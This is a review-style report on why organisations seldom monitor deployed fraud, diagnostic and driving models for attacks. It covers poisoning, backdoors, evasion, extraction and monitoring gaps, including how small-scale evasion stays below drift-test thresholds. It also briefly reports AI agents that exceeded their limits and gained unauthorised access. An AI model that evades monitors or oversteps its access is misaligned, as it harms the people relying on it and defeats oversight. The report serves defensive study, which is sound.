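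In the 2025 survey, 70% of participants reported problems in production. Model performance accounted for 38% of the problems they described, slow responses for 25%, and infrastructure, such as servers that could not handle peak demand, for 14%. Security and privacy violations made up 11%. This category includes data leaks as well as poisoning and model theft, so the share that involved attacks on models is probably smaller. But if an attacker had reduced a model's accuracy and nobody recognised the attack, the participant would have reported a performance problem.

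Three-quarters of people who monitored their models had encountered problems, compared with fewer than half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal faults that others miss, or people may start monitoring after something goes wrong. Either way, seeing no problems is weak evidence that an unmonitored model is working properly.

Participants were asked what they considered important to monitor and could choose several aspects. Performance received the most choices, at 12% of the total, followed by response time at 11% and safety at 9%. Security received 8%, level with privacy, fairness and resource use. Security was only four percentage points behind performance, so a lack of stated interest does not explain much of why organisations miss attacks.

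The practitioners mostly described conventional security measures. Naveed and colleagues' table of the replies includes adversarial attacks, leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. But the tools listed for finding them are security scanners, SIEM software and a web application firewall, which filters requests to a website. The data are security logs, access logs, breach reports and "anomalous patterns". Such a firewall can block malicious code, but a fraudster's payment contains none. The table does not include how many practitioners used each tool, so it shows that some thought of attacks but not how many could detect one. In separate interviews by the security researcher Jaron Mink and colleagues, no participant monitored for attacks.

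There is limited evidence from finance. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) reports minimal monitoring for drift and minimal testing against attacks, based on six interviews and 14 survey responses from banks and consultancies. The models help security staff analyse information about hackers, so the finding does not directly concern fraud detection, but it does show that even models used by security teams received little protection.

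In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues found that sources most often covered operational performance (such as speed and cost), input drift, output drift and safety. The review has no separate category for attacks. Its safety category includes adversarial behaviour but also harmful content and policy breaches, and much of the material concerns chatbot filters. Monitoring for concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to correct answers, was the least common and appeared in only two sources. This gap matters for fraud detection because successful evasion causes much the same change, making payments that look honest more likely to be fraudulent than before.

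### False alarms, thresholds and missing answers

In their 2025 survey, Naveed and colleagues also asked people who monitored their models what they found difficult. Only 34% of the sample, or about 31 people, answered, so the following percentages are rough.

| Difficulty | Share of the difficulties reported |
|---|---|
| Extra work, computing and storage, including false alarms | 40% |
| Setting up monitors and choosing metrics and thresholds | 31% |
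| Connecting monitoring tools to existing systems | 21% |
| Poor or missing data, including correct answers | 8% |

The threshold for a drift test affects how often it raises false alarms. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common drift test that participants mentioned, compares two sets of values, such as last month's payment amounts and today's. For every amount, it calculates the share of payments in each set that are no larger. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between those two shares. With n payments in each set and the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the test signals drift when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n).

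A bank that ran this test once a day on 50 features of its payments would get an average of two or three false alarms a day, even if nothing had changed (50 × 0.05 = 2.5). The test also becomes more sensitive as the volume of data grows. With 1,000 payments in each set, D must exceed 6.1 percentage points to raise an alarm, but with 1,000,000 it only has to exceed 0.19 percentage points. Real but harmless changes, such as slightly smaller purchases on a Monday, then trigger alarms. Engineers can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but they will miss more small changes. One participant in the 2025 survey complained of "noisy alerts", and others described becoming worn out by them.

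Naveed and colleagues suggest that integration is difficult partly because many systems were designed without monitoring in mind. Participants had to build the connections that carry data from the model to the monitoring tool, and some found no tool suitable for a small system. Respondents to the 2022 survey most often mentioned having to develop their own tools and choose suitable metrics, frequently without experience of either.

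Correct answers can arrive late or never. When a bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent, because the customer had no chance to dispute it. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues describe how, more generally, acting on a model's output can remove the evidence needed to check it. Engineers then rely on indirect signs such as drift in the distribution of the model's inputs, which can occur without a loss of accuracy and can be absent when accuracy falls.

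After an alarm, somebody also has to find the cause. In the 2026 review, finding the cause was the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 of the 94 sources, followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills, in 30. A fall in accuracy could begin in the incoming data, the software that prepares it, the model or the application that uses the answer. No source described monitoring that covered every layer of such a system. To investigate a suspected attack on a fraud model, an analyst would want to connect the account, the payment, the score and any later dispute, but different teams may hold these records.

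Participants in the 2025 survey estimated how long they took to find and fix a problem. The estimate was less than a day for 16%, one or two days for 44%, three to five days for 23%, and a week or longer for 16%. These estimates cover problems of every kind, including crashes that somebody would notice immediately. They exclude problems that nobody found, so they are weak evidence of how long an attack might last.

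Buying a monitoring tool may not solve these problems. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in other controlled settings, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Vehicle makers have especially little evidence to draw on, because only one source in the review covered models that run on a device instead of a central computer. That source did concern safety-critical systems.

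### Attacks that performance monitoring might catch by accident

Performance monitoring can reveal an attack that changes something engineers already measure. How likely it is to do so depends on the type of attack and how many cases the attack affects.

| Attack | What might reveal it | What could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that harms the whole model | Lower accuracy | Late or missing labels |
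| Targeted poisoning or a backdoor | Errors concentrated in a small group, if engineers check that group | Averages over all cases |
| Evasion | A shift in inputs or scores, if many people use the same trick | A small number of altered inputs |
| Model extraction | More traffic, higher costs or unusual inputs | Slow queries that resemble ordinary use |
| Membership inference | More traffic, if the attacker tests many records | A few queries about realistic records |

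Membership inference is probably the hardest of these attacks to catch. The attacker only sends queries, the model returns correct outputs, and no later label will show that anything was wrong. Extraction is hard to catch for the same reasons, but it usually takes more queries.

The chance of detecting evasion depends heavily on how many payments are disguised. If a method for disguising payments spreads among thousands of fraudsters, the amounts or merchants they choose may produce visible drift. An attacker who disguises 20 payments in a million, as in the earlier example, can change D by at most 0.002 percentage points. The change would have to be nearly 100 times larger to set off the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, even at a setting that would already produce too many alarms. Checking small groups of payments separately would make detection more likely, but the 2026 review found that relatively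 few sources discussed this.

Even when a monitor raises an alarm, engineers may treat the attack as an ordinary fault. Participants in the 2025 survey usually responded to falling accuracy by retraining the model, sometimes automatically. If poisoned records are still in the training data, the new model will learn from them too. Participants commonly added computing capacity to deal with slow responses and overloaded servers. That would restore normal service for customers, but also let somebody copying the model send queries faster.

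## Why do organisations not watch for attacks on their models?

To find out why organisations leave their models undefended, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, 2023) interviewed 21 people who build predictive models or prepare data for them. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored a model for attacks.

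The researchers recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and interviewed them for an average of 80 minutes. The advertisement didn't mention security, so it should not have favoured people already interested in the subject. One participant worked on models for a bank and another on detecting faulty car parts, but none reported working on diagnosis or driving. Freelancers may also know less than permanent staff about what a company's security team does, which could make the security and machine-learning teams look more separate than they are.

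### Learning what a project requires

Participants said new methods appeared faster than anyone could follow, so they mostly learned what a project, compliance course or degree required. These requirements rarely included attacks on models. Company security courses covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had encountered the subject at university, and each could name at least one threat to a real system, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had come across it by chance in podcasts or on social media. The more detailed material was in research papers, which several participants found hard to understand and harder to apply.

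Participants doubted that clients and managers, who often set a project's goals, knew about the attacks either. This ignorance can sustain itself. A client who has never heard of evasion won't ask for protection against it, so the engineer has little reason to learn about it and can't warn the next client.

The exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence, who had expert colleagues and worked on projects that took attacks into account because the team saw them "all the time". Even so, clients often did not ask for protection, and the team had to insist on it.

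### Wrong ideas about what an attacker needs

Some participants knew about an attack but misjudged who could carry it out. One, whose company let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, was worried about evasion but thought an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems. In fact, any client could have tried it through the ordinary service. Anyone who makes this mistake will overlook customers as possible attackers.

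The participant at the bank expected the security team to stop an attack before it reached the models. But clients could send inputs to the models and receive the answers, so a dishonest client could have extracted information without getting past the team's defences.

Trust in ordinary security is partly justified. Anderson's 2021 talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew lessons from a Microsoft exercise that tested systems by attacking them. Anderson called access control and permissions the most significant safeguard for machine-learning systems. These controls limit who can query a model or change its training data, but they don't show what a permitted user is trying to achieve.

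Misunderstandings also appeared after the interviewers had defined the attacks and given examples, and clearing them up took a detailed discussion. A short awareness course may therefore not be enough.

Participants also had little evidence about how vulnerable their own models were. Only one had deliberately tested a model's resistance to attack. Participants routinely measured accuracy, and some tried to make their models fail. One promised colleagues "a treat" if they could break a model with any input they liked. Such tests can reveal problems with negative numbers or strange formats, but they are unlikely to find the small, calculated changes that many evasion attacks use.

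### Who is responsible?

An attack such as a backdoor can enter through one team's work and cause errors in another's. Mink and colleagues found that people at different stages of a project often knew little about each other's work. A data engineer did not know what the models would need, and several data scientists did not know how their data had reached them. The participant at the bank had never worked on a project with the security team. In an organisation like this, one person may notice odd records and another may notice the errors they cause, without either knowing enough about the other's work to connect the two.

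When interviewers asked who should protect the models, participants' answers included security programmers, web developers, the IT department and the company's owner. Only one participant reported a dedicated team. Some removed private data or took other precautions because they felt personally obliged to, but others did only what their employer had assigned.

More recent interviews suggest that these divisions persist. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in core business processes. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer responsibilities. Ten also spoke of having to take other companies' compliance on "blind faith", and three regarded the supplier or developer of an AI system as accountable for it. The researchers recruited people they already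 knew professionally, included no machine-learning engineers, and asked about trustworthy AI in general. Their results support the claim that responsibility is often unclear, but don't show that this is why organisations don't monitor for attacks.

Buying a model from a supplier also divides the information needed to spot an attack. The supplier may know how the model works and see queries from many customers, while the bank that uses it knows which account made a payment and whether anyone later disputed it. Either could miss an attack that would be visible in their combined records. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 31% of businesses that had bought ready-made AI products had security practices specifically for AI, compared with 63% of those that had paid someone to develop a system for them. The second group contained only 35 businesses, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may be partly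 because a business commissioning a system has to discuss what it should do, and security may come up then. In the 2025/2026 survey, only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, had reviewed the cyber security risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

Three polls covered who is in charge of AI or its security. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, published results from 2026 in *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds* describes a 2026 survey by Check Point, a security company. Security Magazine reported on a 2025 survey by Acuvity, which sells AI security products.

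| Poll | Security chief or team | Head of IT or technology | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 13% | 18% | Board or executives 28%; don't know 20% |
| Check Point | 44% | 36% | Committee from several departments 40% |
| Acuvity | 14.5% | 29% | Chief data officer 17%; infrastructure teams 15% |

The answers to the Check Point survey add up to 120%, so some respondents apparently named more than one party as "primarily" accountable. ISACA asked about ultimate responsibility for AI rather than its security, which may explain why so many people chose the board. None of the polls dealt specifically with attacks on predictive models. Still, no answer reached 50% in any of them, and their results on the security team's role differ widely.

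A written policy does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In the Check Point survey, 45% of organisations had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. *SecMLOps* (2026), a proposed framework for securing machine learning throughout its life, assigns security duties to each role. For example, data scientists design models to resist attacks, and the engineers who deploy models monitor them.

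### Accuracy, deadlines and cost

Several participants in the 2023 interviews had too little time to learn about defences, let alone build them. The data scientist in defence intelligence estimated that proper protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another participant said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because the lower accuracy would cost the bank money, so the security staff would have to adapt.

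The objection about accuracy applies to defences that change the model, such as training methods that make it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. A separate monitor can examine inputs and outputs without changing the model, which is one reason Mink and colleagues recommend that companies start with lightweight monitoring. The bank's concern about accuracy therefore does not explain why it would fail to monitor, unless the monitor also blocks payments, including some honest ones. Monitoring does take staff time and storage, and engineers already complain about false alarms from their existing monitors.

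Security chiefs apparently worry less about budgets than these interviews suggest. Corsica Technologies' *AI Security and Exposure* cites a survey in which 50% of security chiefs named a lack of expertise as an obstacle to securing AI, 48% limited knowledge of where their organisation used it, 36% a lack of dedicated tools, and only 17% budget constraints. Corsica sells IT and security services, so it has an interest in presenting expertise as the problem. Expertise also costs money, and a company that wanted it enough could hire specialists or train its staff.

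### When neglect is reasonable

An organisation might know about attacks on models and sensibly decide not to look for them. Let p be the expected number of attacks a year, L the loss that monitoring would avert in each, and C the yearly cost of monitoring. For an organisation that cares only about its average costs, monitoring pays if

p × L > C.

Monitoring can't be expected to avert all the damage from an attack, because a monitor may miss the attack or raise an alarm too late. Suppose a hospital uses a model only to sort internal paperwork. It expects one attack in a hundred years, and monitoring would avert £200,000 of the damage. The expected benefit of monitoring is £2,000 a year, which would not pay for an analyst.

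Economists have studied more general versions of this choice. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) summarises the best-known one, which Gordon and Loeb published in 2002. They assumed that extra spending reduces the chance of a breach, but by less and less as spending grows. For the two broad types of breach probability they considered, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss expected without the extra spending. A company with an expected loss of £10,000 should spend no more than about £3,700, even if more spending would make it safer.

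The best amount can also be zero. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that deploys AI on a scale α and spends d on security. The chance of a breach is α/(α + d), and the damage is λαθ, where λ reflects how severe a breach would be and θ how capable the AI is. For a given α, the firm therefore wants to minimise its expected loss plus its security spending:

λα²θ/(α + d) + d.

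Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = α(√(λθ) − 1) when λθ is greater than 1. If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first pound would reduce the expected loss by no more than a pound. This is true even though the formula makes a breach certain when d is zero. Choi writes about the damage that can follow when capable AI has broad access to a firm's data and systems, so the formula cannot be used to decide what a bank should spend on monitoring a fraud model. It does show that a firm with no defence is not necessarily careless.

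These calculations justify neglect less well when attackers can choose their targets. A fraudster who finds an unguarded model may return to it, so p depends partly on the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the Gordon–Loeb model often recommends too little protection. In some cases it would be worth spending up to the full potential loss. A company's own calculation may also leave out harm to other people. If a vehicle maker pays only part of the cost of a crash, its L will be lower than the total loss.

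Some businesses appear to have decided that they do not need AI-specific security. In DSIT's 2024 survey, 11% of those without AI-specific practices, or plans for them, said they used AI too little to justify special measures, and 10% said their general security covered it. Others had not considered the matter or knew too little about it. The survey did not check whether the businesses' decisions were sound.

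Grosse and colleagues found that organisations that expected more attacks had more defences, which is consistent with weighing costs against risks. Organisations also had more defences if they had already encountered a circumvention or had used AI for longer. Company size did not predict the number of defences, which is a little surprising if cost is the main obstacle, since a large company can spread the cost of an expert over more models. They counted documentation and incident response plans as defences, so these results are only indirect evidence about monitoring for attacks.

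### Estimating attacks from an empty record

To use the formula, an organisation needs a value for p. If it cannot detect attacks, its own history is a poor source for that value, because it will have few or no attacks on record, however many it has suffered.

Suppose a bank suffers an average of two attacks a year on its fraud model. Monitoring would cost £60,000 a year and avert £40,000 of loss per attack, or £80,000 a year, so it would be worth buying. The bank's existing tools detect only one attack in 20, or an average of 0.1 a year. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance that the bank notices none in three years is e^(−0.3), or about 74%. Having noticed none, the bank puts the probability of an attack at zero and decides against monitoring. Without monitoring, it will probably notice none in the next three years either.

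An empty record is weaker evidence that attacks are rare if the organisation would have noticed only a small share of them. If it would have noticed a share q of attacks and has noticed none in n years, the true rate could be as high as about 3/(q × n) attacks a year, at the 95% confidence level. The table gives this upper limit for three years.

| Share of attacks noticed | Highest rate compatible with an empty record |
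|---|---|
| 100% | 1 a year |
| 50% | 2 a year |
| 5% | 20 a year |
| None | No limit |

A bank could estimate what share of attacks its staff notice by hiring people to attack its model and counting how many attempts are noticed. It would then know how far to trust a record that shows no attacks, but not how often real attackers try. A bank that nobody has attacked will have the same empty record as one that has missed every attack, so the record does not justify spending money on monitoring.

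National statistics do not solve the problem. DSIT warns that its 2025/2026 survey includes only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report, so there are likely to be hidden attacks it does not count. L is also hard to estimate from experience. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack of any kind, the median perceived cost of the most disruptive one was £0, but the worst-affected 5% put the cost at £4,000 or more. A typical firm can therefore learn little from its own experience about the rare, expensive cases that can make security worth paying for.

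The same difficulty affects the link between past attacks and defences. An attack may persuade an organisation to protect itself, or an organisation with more protective measures may notice attacks that others miss. A survey that covers both at the same time cannot show which came first. The data scientist in defence intelligence had expert colleagues and saw frequent attacks, and either could have led to the other.

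### Ignorance or choice?

Nearly half of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of evasion, so they cannot have personally decided to accept its risk. Their employers could have decided to, perhaps because they judged that training was not worth the money, but the interviews contain little sign that anyone had assessed the risk first. The participant who thought evasion required a break-in did assess it, but was wrong about that requirement. A tester could show this in an afternoon by sending altered inputs through the ordinary service, without needing to know how often attacks occur.

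It is much harder to tell whether having nobody responsible for monitoring causes neglect or results from it. A company that considers attacks unlikely has little reason to put anyone in charge of watching for them, but without someone in charge, it may never find out how likely they are. The interviews cannot show which barrier matters most because they included no comparison group of organisations that monitor for attacks.

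To help find out why teams don't watch for attacks, a large bank could give all its model teams the same free monitoring tool. In half of the teams, chosen at random, it would also make a named person responsible for investigating the tool's alarms. If only those teams kept using the tool, unclear responsibility would be a good explanation for the earlier neglect. If both groups soon abandoned it, the work involved or doubts about the threat would be more likely explanations.

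## How often are deployed models attacked, and what can incident records show?

Several groups publish collections of AI incidents, but nobody can calculate an attack rate from them. The collections mix real attacks with researchers' demonstrations and accidental failures, and they omit attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. So a bank that can't estimate an attack rate from its own history can't get one from these collections either.

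### Three public collections

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies. The Responsible AI Collaborative, also a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports of harm involving AI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which lists weaknesses in AI systems, with examples.

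| Collection | Who supplies entries | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case studies | MITRE, partner companies and the public | Real attacks and demonstrations | 33 in September 2025; 68 in a later count |
| AIID | Journalists, users and researchers | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI, with or without an attacker | 1,366 incidents in March 2026 |
| AVID | Outside contributors | Security flaws, bias and poor performance | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website in early 2026 |

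The ATLAS counts come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and from *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, an undated guide by EC-Council, a company that certifies security staff. Neither separates the case studies into attacks and demonstrations. MITRE grades each attack technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. But one real incident is enough for the top grade, so the grades don't show how often attackers use a technique.

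In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit a project with outside companies for more than 20 new case studies. The contributors included the hospital company HCA Healthcare and five banks, among them JPMorganChase and Lloyds, but no vehicle maker. At least a few large banks therefore take attacks on AI seriously enough to help catalogue them, although much of the new material concerns chatbots and AI agents.

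The AIID figure comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The database held 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). A raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often that use causes harm, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains. The growth therefore need not mean that AI has become more dangerous.

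None of these sources gives a count of attacks in finance, healthcare or vehicles. The AIID has optional fields for the sector and the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently and most reports lack them. Filtering on those fields to count attacks on banks would therefore miss an unknown number. In one classification they cite, transport and health are among the sectors with the most AI harm, but that harm includes accidents.

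Even the size of a collection can be uncertain. The updated version of the proposal *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that AVID had more than 1,500 entries in July 2026. That count may include records that AVID's website didn't display. The proposal also lists 31 ATLAS case studies for the same month, fewer than MITRE listed the year before, so some of its figures are probably out of date. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a claim that an ATLAS dataset contains 500 attacks. That is seven times the highest count of case studies, so the claim must refer to something else.

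### Six real attacks

*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) is the best attempt to separate attackers from researchers, but its search is now three years old. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six collections, including the AIID, AVID and two databases of ordinary computer security, for real events in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI itself and did demonstrable harm.

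Six incidents met all four conditions. Another 27 met three conditions fully and the fourth partly, and most of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent. Eight more might have qualified, but their entries contained too little detail to tell. The two security databases yielded no incidents.

None of the six incidents involved fraud detection, diagnosis or driving. The closest was an attack on a local government tax system in China, in which criminals used a hijacked camera to defeat the facial recognition that controlled access, and then made $77 million through fraudulent invoices. In three others, people manipulated Twitter bots or got disinformation past Facebook's filters. In the fifth, users uploaded many versions of a suicide video to get it past TikTok's filters. Five would be a fairer count, because the sixth was an attack on ordinary software, in which somebody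 replaced a component of PyTorch, the model-building toolkit, with malicious code.

Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for finding so few attacks on AI: they may be rare, victims may not report them, the reports may be somewhere else, or the search may have missed them. They think each probably played a part. Attacks on self-driving cars were relatively common among the less certain cases, but the researchers attribute this to the attention such cars get from academics and journalists.

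*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly collected. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Published reports often left out details about the company and its AI system that would have helped the researchers work out the attacker's motive.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

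Many research papers on evasion use a model's gradient to calculate how to alter an input. The gradient is the list of values ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measure how much the model's score f(x) changes when each number xᵢ in the input x changes slightly. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that criminals mostly use simpler methods, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against the more elaborate ones.

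They first searched the AIID and found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). They then examined the commercial phishing-page detector described earlier, which attackers evaded with tricks such as cropping and blurring. Their slides mention about 9,000 uncertain cases in July 2022, while NIST's account gives 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The 100 evasive pages came from a small subset of the remaining cases, so they don't show what share of phishing pages use such tricks.

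The second case was Facebook's spam detection system, which has several layers that combine models with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as large numbers of test queries. Because the result arrives after a delay and depends on more than one layer, an attacker can't easily tell which model stopped a message or use the result to improve the next attempt.

The third was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the second result, because the time saved may be worth more than the 288 extra queries. Yet the researchers reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that only three gave a cost in money, and none included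 the cost of human work.

This is good evidence that simple attacks can work and that some criminals use them, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The phishing sample contained only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so an attack that produced a confident wrong answer would never have reached the researchers. The AIID relies heavily on news reports, and journalists can rarely tell how an attacker calculated an input. In the slides for their talk, the researchers ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

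Two papers repeat this conclusion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to models that detect network intrusions. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so they add little independent evidence about what attackers do now.

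### How much access do outsiders have?

An attack that works in a laboratory may need access that a real attacker doesn't have. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the assumptions in research papers with a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% worked on a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to send it inputs, the usual requirements for a gradient attack. The share rose to 34.6% if the attacker didn't need the model.

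The next table compares the number of queries that published attacks needed with the number that participants said outsiders could make.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Participants' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100–1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000–100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |
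| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

The researchers conclude that papers concentrate on a middle range that is rare in practice, but a system that permits 100,000 queries also permits an attack that needs 500. About 24% of systems (the last three numerical rows combined) allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for ten of the eleven evasion attacks. The research assumptions are therefore too generous for most systems but realistic for a substantial minority.

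Research on poisoning showed a similar mismatch with practice. In 13 of the 16 papers in one review, the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. In the survey, 71.6% of participants said outsiders had no access to the training data, although some of these participants' organisations got some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have tampered with it before it was collected.

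These figures probably understate how much access a bank's customers have. They cover only access by third parties, and the questionnaire counted clients' access as access within the company, so they exclude a fraudster with a genuine account. About 13 participants worked in finance and insurance, 42 in healthcare and 25 in the car industry, but the paper gives no separate results for these groups.

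Grosse and colleagues suggest that attackers' limited access to models may help explain why so few incidents are known. That seems plausible for a model inside a company's own network, but it is a poor explanation in the case of a fraud model that scores every customer's payments.

### Cheaper expertise

Apruzzese and colleagues collected their evidence before capable AI agents existed. By 2026, these agents had very probably made some attacks easier. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Pustozerova and colleagues mention incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. These cases involve AI as a tool for breaking into computers, but the same abilities could help someone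 write and test an attack on a model.

Suppose an attack on a fraud model takes 40 hours of an expert's time at £50 an hour and 320 test payments that cost £1 each. The total is £2,320, of which £2,000 is labour. If an AI agent does the expert's work for £100, the total falls to £420, and the test payments make up about three-quarters of it. Attacks that were not worth an expert's time may then become profitable, and a bank's limits on test payments matter more.

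Because AI agents can write the code for elaborate attacks, they could also weaken the argument that attackers will stick to simple methods. But an agent doesn't give the attacker the model's parameters or remove a limit on queries, and it makes simple attacks easier too. Nobody has measured how these changes have affected the number of attacks on predictive models.

### What an empty year means

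Suppose an organisation suffers an average of five attacks a year and has a 10% chance of noticing each one. The chance that it records none in a given year is e^(−0.5), or 61%, by the same calculation as for the bank that noticed no attacks in three years. If it had an 80% chance of noticing each attack, the chance of recording none would be e^(−4), or about 2%.

A bank can use these numbers to revise its beliefs. Say it starts by thinking that five attacks a year and no attacks at all are equally likely. After an empty year, the probability of five attacks a year is

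0.61/(0.61 + 1) ≈ 38%

with poor detection, and 0.018/(0.018 + 1), or about 2%, with good detection. The good detector has nearly settled the matter, while the poor one has only reduced the probability from 50% to 38%.

This assumes that the bank has a separate chance to notice each attack, but an attacker who finds a trick that works will probably repeat it. If the 10% is instead the chance that the bank's tools can detect that trick at all, and tools that can detect it always do, the probability of a year with no recorded attacks is 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−5), or about 90%. Such a year is then even weaker evidence that attacks are rare.

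Public databases miss even more attacks, because some that are noticed are never disclosed and some that are disclosed are never recorded. Suppose, for example, that a country's banks suffer 1,000 attacks a year. On average, they notice 100 and disclose two of those, and one reaches a database. Because the number varies by chance, the database would gain no cases in 37% of years.

Few organisations know how likely they are to notice an attack. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to estimate this on a scale from 1 to 100, but discarded the answers as uninformative. The average was 50, with a quarter of the answers below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, roughly as if everyone had picked a number at random.

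Mengesha and colleagues propose treating the number of recorded incidents as a lower limit and using other data or expert judgement to estimate the true number. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should not give an estimate. That currently seems to be the case for attacks on fraud-detection, diagnostic and driving models.

Decoys could supply better evidence. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes fake AI services, spread across several cloud providers and regions, that record what visitors try to do. A decoy has no genuine customers, so there is largely no need to tell attackers from honest users. But these decoys imitate AI servers and agents on the open internet, so they would attract people who scan for exposed machines. A fraudster testing a particular bank's model through his own account would have no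 reason to visit them.

### What should victims write down?

More consistent reports would make future records easier to use. For their 2024 proposal, Bieringer and colleagues asked twelve experts what a report on an AI security incident should include. The proposal separates the weakness from the incident, because one weakness can lead to many incidents. A report would describe the model and its version, its intended use, and where its data, parameters and code came from. It would also record who had access, which defences were in place, what the attacker intended, what harm followed and whether other systems could be vulnerable.

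Three of the researchers tested the scheme on five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people both used by the number that either used. Their average agreement was 0.71, which they consider good, while agreement between ChatGPT and the human coders was about 0.55. In late 2025 the proposal became the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. Some early readers found the proposal bureaucratic, and said that people reporting an incident might not know some of the details requested or want to share them outside the company.

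The scheme would still not show how many attacks were attempted, because its definition of an incident requires harm. A fraudster's failed trial payments would not qualify, although they may be the best warning a bank gets. The report must also record malicious intent, which the victim often can't establish from a model's inputs and outputs, so some real attacks would be classified as faults.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that other high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. It proposes a reporting template and monitoring guidelines. It cites a study of generative AI services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A bank that records only its monitors' alarms could miss incidents that customers report when they ring to dispute a payment.

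The newest proposal, from Pustozerova and colleagues in September 2026, draws on 23 experts and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It adds the agent's memory, permissions and the tools it used, so that an investigator can follow the whole sequence. The experts warned that such reports could leak private data and that attackers might target the reporting system. The paper also notes that logs kept for six months, the minimum under EU law, may be gone before anyone recognises a slow-building attack.

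## What can a bank's fraud monitoring fail to see?

A bank's fraud team looks for stolen money rather than for somebody studying its model, and three gaps in its records would help such a person. The bank learns days late whether a payment was fraudulent, it may never find out for payments it refused, and unreported frauds enter the training data as honest payments.

### From the card terminal to the dispute

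In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues described a system based on the one their industrial partner used every day. A payment passes through up to five layers of control, and the cardholder can dispute it afterwards.

| Stage | What happens | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
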